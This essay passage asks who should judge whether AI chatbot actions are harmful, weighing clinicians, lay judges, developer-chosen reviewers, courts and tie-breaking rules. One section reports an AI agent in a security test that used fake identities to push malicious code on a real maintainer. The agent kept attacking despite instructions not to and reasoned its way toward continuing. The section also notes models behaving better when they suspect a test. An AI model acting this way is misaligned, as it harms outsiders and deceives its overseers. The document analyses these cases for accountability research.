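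**Imposing liability or withdrawal.** A court that orders a company to pay damages, or a regulator that takes a chatbot off the market, uses the power of the state, so the political arguments apply almost unchanged. An expert's opinion that the chatbot caused harm can be excellent evidence, but it can't by itself entitle anyone to take the company's money or close its service. Those actions require a law and a procedure that people have reason to accept, with a chance to appeal.

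Brennan's principle also applies most strongly here, because the decision is forced on people and the stakes are high for users as well as the company. Some people have no support except AI, and withdrawing a chatbot could take that away from people it had never harmed. A jury that guessed because it found the technical evidence boring would have no more right to withdraw the chatbot than a self-appointed panel of clinicians would.

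Courts can combine expertise with authority by deciding how much weight expert opinion should have. In *Bolam*, the court let medical opinion determine whether the hospital had been negligent. The UK Supreme Court took back part of that role in *Montgomery* when it ruled that doctors alone shouldn't decide which risks to disclose. The doctors' expertise hadn't changed, but they lost some of what Dowding calls governance authority, which the courts had lent them.

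### When the majority is the boss

Denying experts the final say doesn't leave everyone free to decide for themselves, because majorities often want to boss people around, as Caplan (2006) points out in *The Bossy Majority*. A panel of economists that blocked a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority. Caplan adds that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do so when you don't. Estlund (2006), in *On Bosses*, accepts that majorities boss people too and that some bosses can be legitimate, and argues only that knowing best isn't what makes them legitimate.

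A poll about Case B could easily have the effect Caplan describes. Most respondents will never receive a referral, and the people most likely to receive one may be less keen on referrals than the general public is. A clinician who has seen patients leave after an unwanted referral might protect that minority better than the poll would.

American history gives reasons to be wary of both kinds of power. Southern states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and justified the tests as a way to ensure a competent electorate. Estlund notes that this deprived politics of an important perspective on injustice. Mulligan replies that officials designed the tests to exclude Black voters, not to measure literacy. Mulligan adds that Louisiana's voters repeatedly elected segregationist politicians, and suggests that the state's university professors might have passed more just laws.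 Perhaps they would have, but Black citizens would still have had to rely on other people to notice the injustices done to them.

Bhatia (2020) argues in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* that those deliberating about people's interests should include them, even if they aren't the best judges of those interests. This principle applies to both majorities and experts. The user in Case B may be wrong about the danger, but the judges still need to hear from them. A clinical panel that reads only the transcript doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a poll of a thousand people who have never been suicidal.

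## Reviewers employed or chosen by the developer

The developer often hires or picks the clinicians who judge a conversation like Case B. A user who learns this may dismiss their verdict as the developer's opinion of itself. That complaint can refer to three different defects: dependence, circularity and closure.

### Dependence, circularity and closure

Reviewers depend on the company they are judging if it pays them or gives them access to the evidence. A clinician on contract may worry about getting the next contract, and an unpaid researcher may worry about losing access to the logs.

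A review is circular if the company wrote the standard. It can show that the chatbot met the company's standard, but not that the standard is right. A review is closed if outsiders can't read it or the people it concerns can't appeal.

A review can have one defect without the others. If a staff physician judges the broth advice by ordinary pediatric guidelines and publishes the result, the review is dependent but neither circular nor closed. If a government inspector only checks whether a company followed its own policy, the review is independent but circular. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o were company insiders and judged the model by the company's Model Spec, so their review was both dependent and circular, but they still noticed something wrong.

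Expertise doesn't make reviewers less dependent on the company. A better clinician on the same contract has the same incentives, and may be better at finding respectable reasons for the answer the company wants. Expertise doesn't fix closure either, because outsiders can't learn from a review they never see. It can help with circularity, since an expert can tell when a standard is wrong. But the company has to ask its experts about the standard as well as the answers, and it still decides whether to change anything.

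None of this matters much in Case A, where any pediatrician could quickly check the verdict. In Case B, it's hard even to guess which way a dependent reviewer would lean, so the user can't correct for any bias. A developer that wants people to keep chatting would prefer to hear that dropping the referral was fine, while one that fears lawsuits would prefer to hear that the chatbot should have pressed harder.

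### OpenAI's clinicians

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The experts came from the company's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. OpenAI built the network, so it chose the reviewers, but it doesn't explain in the post how it selected them or whether it paid them.

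OpenAI also wrote the standard. Its staff compile detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. Outside experts then review the definitions. Some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies or gave general guidance, so their knowledge probably shaped the standard as well as the scores, though OpenAI decided what to do with their advice.

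OpenAI's headline estimate was that replies falling short of the "desired behavior" in its guides had become 65% to 80% less common. This doesn't measure the reduction in harm to people, and it isn't the clinicians' own figure. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model. OpenAI also ran an automated test on difficult conversations. The table gives the reduction in undesired replies by each method. The automated figures are calculated from the compliance rates that OpenAI published.

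| Subject | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test | Estimate from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | about 90% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | about 60% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | about 95% | about 80% |

The clinicians' figures are lower in every row. They are also in a different order, with the most improvement on suicide, where the automated test found the least. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the lower figures don't show that the company's own measures overstate the improvement. The clinicians still found a substantial improvement, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing their lower figures.

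Circularity is a bigger problem for the automated test. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade each reply by checking whether it breaks the relevant OpenAI policy. OpenAI also uses its guides to teach the model how to respond. Training a model on a guide should raise its score on a test based on that guide, whether the guide is good or bad. If OpenAI's guides required a second referral, a model that learned to press people like the user in Case B would score better, and the test couldn't reveal that this was a mistake.

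The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. That range corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if each called a fifth undesirable. OpenAI didn't publish the proportion of replies called undesirable alongside the agreement figures.

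Even on the generous reading, the clinicians disagreed about roughly one reply in four. A developer that trains a model on those replies has to follow one opinion, blend them or leave the reply out. The clinicians' approval therefore can't fully explain how a chatbot behaves in disputed cases, because someone at the company also decided how to handle the disagreement.

The post includes two sample replies but not the guides, so a user can't learn from it how OpenAI's standard treats a refused referral. The post also offers no way to contest a verdict. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by publishing the guides and the replies that the clinicians disagreed about. Other psychiatrists could then judge whether the standard was any good.

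### Two assessments of one attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, and a developer both had reason to judge the same AI conduct. AISI was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, says that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet.

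Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not part of the exercise, and used false identities to press for the code's approval. The project never accepted the code.

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic, the developer, both published detailed assessments. AISI's is a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), with a public summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

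The two bodies agree on most points. Both treat the conduct as a serious failure by the model, and Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models showed much less of this behavior.

Mythos 5 might be excused if it had taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. AISI tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the record just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four such edits, the model's answers to direct questions usually acknowledged that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But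 when they let it continue the task, it still attacked, and did so in every sample even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its bad arguments always favored carrying on. For instance, it often inferred the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. They note that Anthropic had found a similar slant in Mythos 5's reasoning during an earlier incident.

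The verdicts differ on why the newer models behave better. In AISI's set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. AISI won't confidently credit the training, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

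Anthropic has an obvious interest in its answer, since it sells the newer models. But AISI's caution rests on evidence that anyone can assess, and it's a good reason for doubt whatever Anthropic's motives are. Researchers would need to know how Anthropic trained the models to settle the question, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they lack this information.

AISI had a stake in the incident too. It had left the internet connected and turned off some safeguards. Cyber Daily reports that AISI admitted setting up some tasks wrongly, which left them with no apparent solution and pushed the models toward transgressive ones. AISI's testing looks better if the model was to blame, and Anthropic looks better if the testing was. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's first statement, in August, called for a broader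 conversation about how to test AI agents safely. Yet by October neither was giving the explanation that suited it best. Anthropic condemned its model, and AISI stressed that a secure test must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but its technical report adds that the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings. Both also read the same transcripts. AISI used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run its simulated scenarios, and analyzed the models' full private reasoning, which developers don't normally show to outsiders. None of this makes the verdict wrong, but two teams with no contact would have provided better confirmation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is due to review the incident as a third party.

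The two bodies also described the effects differently. AISI wrote that the incident caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic wrote that the unsanctioned actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true if "harm" means damage to someone's computer. But the maintainer had to deal with a deceptive campaign by an AI system they had never chosen to use. They might reasonably count the lost time and the deception as a setback to their interests, and technical expertise about the model would not show that they were wrong.

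### What insiders can do

The best argument for in-house reviewers is that they can look at almost everything. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An outside reviewer would have needed the company's help to start such a search.

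Still, an earlier and quicker scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review helped by making insiders check what they had. Asking Claude to look for misconduct by Claude is also somewhat circular. If the models share a blind spot, it could hide an incident from the whole search. A human check of a random sample would help to reveal that blind spot.

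Insiders can also judge a model before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, argues that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than such tests take place. Apollo is an outside evaluator and wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

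Insiders can also act faster. AISI, which ran the test itself, contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, while the two careful assessments took until late October. If a chatbot is telling parents to give newborns broth, a staff physician should be able to stop it that afternoon without waiting for an independent panel.

Insiders sometimes condemn their own company's system, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Their criticism can be stronger evidence of harm than an outsider's. Suppose that 100 of 200 actions were harmful. An outside reviewer flags 80 of the harmful actions and 20 of the harmless ones, so 80% of the flags are correct. A staff reviewer who is reluctant to criticize flags only 50 harmful actions and 5 harmless ones, so 91% of the flags are correct. But 34% of the actions that the staff reviewer clears (50 of 145) were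 harmful, compared with 20% of those that the outsider clears (20 of 100).

A user should therefore take a company's admissions more seriously than its reassurances, though some admissions are easier to make than others. AISI had already made the Mythos 5 incident public, so Anthropic could hardly have denied it, and criticizing an older model is easier when the newer ones look better. Anthropic's disclosure of incidents it found in its own logs is more impressive, because outsiders might never have learned of them.

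### Terms for outside reviewers

Developers have begun to give outsiders some of the access that insiders have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert and independent, meaning that they don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

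This is more open than METR's earlier arrangement with several companies, which approved what non-public information METR could disclose for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Redactions can still remove a lot. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of the models, and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced its new terms, and concerned the pace of research rather than harm. But if METR judged an action harmful and most of its best evidence were redacted, readers would also have to trust METR because they couldn't check its reasons.

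METR was at least able to point out a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's claim. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

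Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. The last point is the most serious, because even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the company's permission to see the logs, and could lose it. METR did publish the discrepancy, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but one example can't show what else it might have left out.

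OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September 2026 the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A company that chooses the questions can steer reviewers away from a weakness without influencing their answers, which is a mild form of circularity. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

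*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce, gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week project due to start in early December 2026. Transluce accepts no payment for the project. OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

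Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests measure behavior such as deception. This addresses circularity more directly than asking experts to score answers with the company's guide, because the company's tests are themselves under review. However, the ban on publishing about internal models is a serious weakness, because outsiders can't test those models themselves.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But if an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm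 something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also think it falls far short. Even so, the reviewers' right to explain what the company withheld is valuable, because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused a request can trust the verdict less on that point and still trust it on others.

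Both companies agreed to these reviews voluntarily and could decline to renew them. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will remove part of that choice by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first such requirement in any US state. The legal duty gives auditors some authority that doesn't come from the company.

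If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will still depend on them to some degree, and if auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, the audits will be circular. An annual audit is also a poor way to judge a single conversation. The user in Case B would benefit more if the auditor asked what happens when a user disputes a clinician's verdict, and whether anyone outside the company ever hears the dispute.

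## Ways to divide the verdict between experts and lay people

Even if someone outside the company heard the dispute in Case B, they would need a rule for what to do when the clinician and the user disagree. They could simply let the expert's verdict stand. Five other arrangements give lay people, or at least those who object, some say:

- **Advice:** experts give their opinion, and lay judges decide.
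- **Facts and values:** experts decide what the action caused or risked, and lay judges decide whether that was bad enough to call it harmful.
- **Either:** an action counts as harmful if the experts or the lay judges say so.
- **Both:** an action counts as harmful only if the experts and the lay judges agree that it was.
- **Appeal:** experts decide, but people who disagree can have the case heard again.

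The "either" and "both" rules each let experts overrule lay people in only one direction. Under "either", one judgment of harm is enough, so a clinician can find harm in a conversation that the user liked but can't dismiss the complaint of a user who felt harmed. Under "both", the clinician and the user must agree that there was harm, so the clinician can dismiss the complaint but can't find harm alone.

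### One thousand actions

In an example with invented numbers, a developer reviews 1,000 actions, 100 of which were harmful. Lay judges catch 50% of the harmful actions and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Experts catch 80% and wrongly flag 10%. The two groups' errors are independent.

Under "either", a harmful action escapes only if both groups miss it, which happens to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of harmful actions. But both groups clear only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the harmless actions, which leaves about 130 false alarms. Under "both", the two groups correctly judge 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the harmful actions to be harmful, and wrongly judge 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the harmless ones to be harmful.

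| Rule | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Findings of harm that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay judges alone | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Experts alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Either | 90 | about 130 | 41% |
| Both | 40 | about 5 | 90% |
| Experts, with appeal to a second panel | 80 | about 17 | 82% |

The lay judges are right in 905 of the 1,000 verdicts and the experts in 890, because most actions are harmless and the lay judges flag few of those. The argument from track records would therefore favor the lay judges here, even though they miss half of the harmful actions.

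The appeal row assumes that people appeal whenever lay judges and experts disagree, which they do on 176 actions, and that a second expert panel is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The result is a majority vote of three, so the improvement comes from adding a third opinion. If the second panel repeated the first panel's mistakes, the appeal would change nothing.

The results also depend on who can appeal. If only the developer can appeal findings of harm, the panels catch 72 harmful actions and raise about 13 false alarms. If only users can appeal the dismissal of their complaints, the panels catch 88 harmful actions and raise about 94 false alarms.

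The results of expert advice depend on how lay judges use it. If they follow the experts in a random half of their disagreements, they catch 65 harmful actions with about 68 false alarms. If they can partly tell good advice from bad, and follow the experts 80% of the time when the experts are right and 20% of the time when the experts are wrong, they catch 80 harmful actions, as many as the experts catch alone, with about 30 false alarms. Lay judges may find it easier to tell good advice from bad when experts explain their reasons.

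In practice, the experts could estimate the chance of harm and the lay judges could set the decision threshold. This division between facts and values can't go in the table because the example assumes that every action either was or wasn't harmful, which leaves nothing for values to decide.

The best rule depends partly on how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. The clinician in Case B considered it nine times as bad, and the user only twice as bad. Given those weights and no appeal, the clinician should prefer "either" and the user should prefer "both". People who disagree about a conversation may therefore also disagree about how to judge it. In this example, though, the clinician and the user would each do better with the appeal open to everyone, if they ignored the 176 extra hearings.

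The differences shrink if the two groups' judgments aren't independent. For example, if the experts flagged everything the lay judges flagged, "either" would give the same results as the experts alone, and "both" the same results as the lay judges alone. In real groups, the judgments probably overlap partly, since a fluent answer can mislead both experts and lay people.

### Hidden harm and groundless complaints

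An expert can overrule lay judges by finding a harm they didn't see or by deciding that their complaint is groundless. A good record at one doesn't show that the expert is good at the other.

In the example, the experts find harm in about 126 actions that the lay judges considered harmless, and are right about 40 of them (32%). They find no harm in about 51 actions that the lay judges considered harmful, and are right about 41 of them (80%). But if 500 of the 1,000 actions had been harmful, the same experts would be right in 81% of the first kind of disagreement and only 31% of the second. A random sample of conversations may be more like the original example, and a batch selected by an automatic filter may be more like the case with 500 harmful actions. So a developer should check how often the experts are right in each kind of disagreement, using the kind of cases they will review.

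The two rulings also require different evidence. An expert can find harm by identifying a single one, such as broth's effect on a newborn's electrolytes. But to dismiss a complaint, the expert has to rule out every harm the person might have suffered, including those outside the expert's field, such as the maintainer's lost time in the Mythos 5 attack.

The consequences of mistakes differ too. Wrongly finding hidden harm can make a chatbot more intrusive for millions of people who were content with it. Dismissing a real harm leaves the injured person without a remedy, and the developer may never learn about a kind of harm it hadn't listed.

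In Case B, the clinician claims to have found a hidden harm and so needs evidence that dropping the subject leaves people worse off. Suppose the user had instead complained that the chatbot wouldn't stop mentioning crisis lines, and the clinician thought this was harmless. The clinician would then need to ask the user how the repeated referrals had affected them.

### Expert witnesses and juries

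American courts often use the advice arrangement, but a judge first decides which experts the jury may hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on enough facts, and that the expert has reliably applied reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court listed questions a judge might ask, including whether anyone has tested the theory, how often the method gives wrong results and whether the field accepts it. Jurors can still reject the expert's opinion.

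This screening can decide a case. Suppose the user in Case B had later died, and a psychiatrist wanted to testify that another referral would have prevented the death. A judge might exclude that opinion because nobody has tested which kind of persistence works best. If the family had no other evidence that the chatbot caused the death, they could lose before a jury heard the case.

Lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health may show how well juries handle such questions. A California judge coordinated 12 of them in February 2026 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The lawyers who requested this expected to question many lay and expert witnesses. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits by December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported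 that day that the suits were still pending, and none appears to have reached a jury.

In one suit, the father of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, according to Focal News. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Before this suit, OpenAI had asked people to reserve judgment in such cases because initial filings often leave out important circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

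A psychiatrist could help a jury decide whether the conversations contributed to the boy's death, but jurors need less help judging whether a company should let a 15-year-old have such conversations.

The families and OpenAI also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, product liability law and its stricter standards don't apply. If it is a product, the experts' role may depend on which test the court uses for a defective design. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that jurors may rely on ordinary consumers' expectations when everyday experience shows how safe a product should be, and that experts may not tell them what those expectations are. For more technical designs, jurors weigh risks against benefits, usually with experts' help. It isn't obvious which test suits ChatGPT, because hundreds of millions of people use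 it but few understand how it works.

A trial can bring out much more of a person's history than a transcript does, but that history can mislead jurors. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in similar cases against social media companies argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Violence at home might be another explanation for a teenager's distress, or it might just make jurors blame the family.

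Many cases also end before a verdict. Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports that the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to minors. Settlements may compensate families, but developers don't learn from them what a jury would have called harmful.

Courts can also reverse the roles, so that lay people advise and a legal professional decides. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge planned to use an advisory jury, whose verdict doesn't bind the judge, in a case where several states accused Meta of designing addictive products. This arrangement would suit a developer that has the right to decide but wants to know how ordinary people see the case, though the developer should explain any decision to reject their view.

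### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians check its work in three stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes them:

| Patients | What physicians do | What happens if the AI makes a mistake |
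|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | The physician can stop it before the patient gets the drug |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterward | The patient may already have used the drug |
| After that | Check a weekly sample | Nobody may notice unless the case is in the sample or the patient complains |

At first, the AI can't prescribe anything that a physician rejects, which resembles "both" except that the AI replaces the lay judge. Later, the physicians' verdicts serve mainly to correct mistakes and improve the system. Loosening oversight this way makes sense if the early results are good, but 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal a rare problem. If 3% of prescriptions were harmful, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 were (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A harm rate of 0.6% would have about the same chance of going unnoticed after 500 patients,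 even if the physicians never missed a mistake.

A physician's approval doesn't prevent a patient from going to court. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), someone physically harmed by the AI can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The agreement also provides for outside auditors vetted by the state, so the company doesn't decide alone who checks its results.

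This is easy to try with acne because patients can see whether their skin improves or burns. In Case B, the user might never know whether another referral would have helped, so their complaints would be a much weaker check on the clinicians.

### How a tie-breaker changed the result

When judges disagree, the rule for breaking ties can greatly affect how much harm an evaluation finds. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three language models on 175 prompts about disability. One response told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave someone with agoraphobia a long list of things that could go wrong outdoors.

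Four annotators with lived experience of disability judged the 525 responses, two for each response. They also had expertise in areas such as accessibility or red teaming (deliberately looking for a system's failures). The pairs agreed on 382 responses and called 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth rater then decided the other 143, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which brought the measured harm rate across all 525 to 23.6%.

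The increase is real, but those two percentages cover different sets of responses. Applying each rule to all 525 responses gives a fairer comparison. (The 67 in the table is calculated from the 17.5%.)

| Rule for the 143 disputed responses | Responses counted as harmful | Share of all 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must call it harmful | 67 | 12.8% |
| The fifth rater decides | 124 | 23.6% |
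| One annotator is enough | 210 | 40.0% |

The rate could therefore have been three times as high under one reasonable rule as under another, for the same model outputs. The fifth rater's rulings didn't change the order of the models, though. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest both before and after them. So the choice of rule matters less to a developer that only wants to compare models than to one that will release a model only if its harm rate is below, say, 20%.

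The fifth rater had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the kind of harm. This is a good reason not to let a technical expert break every tie, though it doesn't show who was right. Agreement was very low on pity (kappa 0.09) and on erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Those harms may depend heavily on how a response treats the person, and a red-teaming expert has no obvious advantage in judging that.

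Disabled contributors had a larger role before the rating began, when they helped decide what annotators would count as harm. They could veto any proposed category that the people concerned didn't recognize as meaningful. A veto works well against irrelevant categories, but it could exclude a harm that people haven't learned to recognize, so a developer should also let experts propose rejected categories again with new evidence.

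### Publishing a split verdict

A developer could publish the disagreement instead of breaking the tie. For Case B, it might report that three of five clinicians called the conversation harmful but most of a group of people with experience of suicidal crises didn't, and give each side's reasons. This avoids averaging expert ratings into an opinion that nobody held, and it keeps a record of the minority's reasons, which may look better once there is more evidence.

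The reasons matter more than the numbers. Before publishing, the developer should have the clinicians correct any oversights, so that readers see only the disagreement that remains.

A split verdict can do harm in Case A. If the developer published a notice that pediatricians considered the broth dangerous but 60% of parents found the advice helpful, a reader might think the danger was still in dispute. The developer should present the danger as settled medical fact and could mention separately that many parents liked the chatbot's tone.

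Publishing judgments can also expose the people who made them. Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts and the models' responses, but not the individual annotations, to protect the annotators' privacy. With only four annotators, readers might be able to guess who judged what, and a judgment about mental illness could reveal something about the person who made it. A developer can reduce this risk by using larger groups and reporting reasons without linking them to individuals, though this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a particular judge was careless.

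A split verdict also doesn't settle what a chatbot should do after a user refuses help. Courts also have to decide cases when jurors disagree, and in California nine of the twelve jurors in a civil case can return a binding verdict. A developer that publishes a split verdict should say which side it followed, who made that choice and what evidence would change it. Otherwise, the developer could use the disagreement to justify whatever it already wanted to do.
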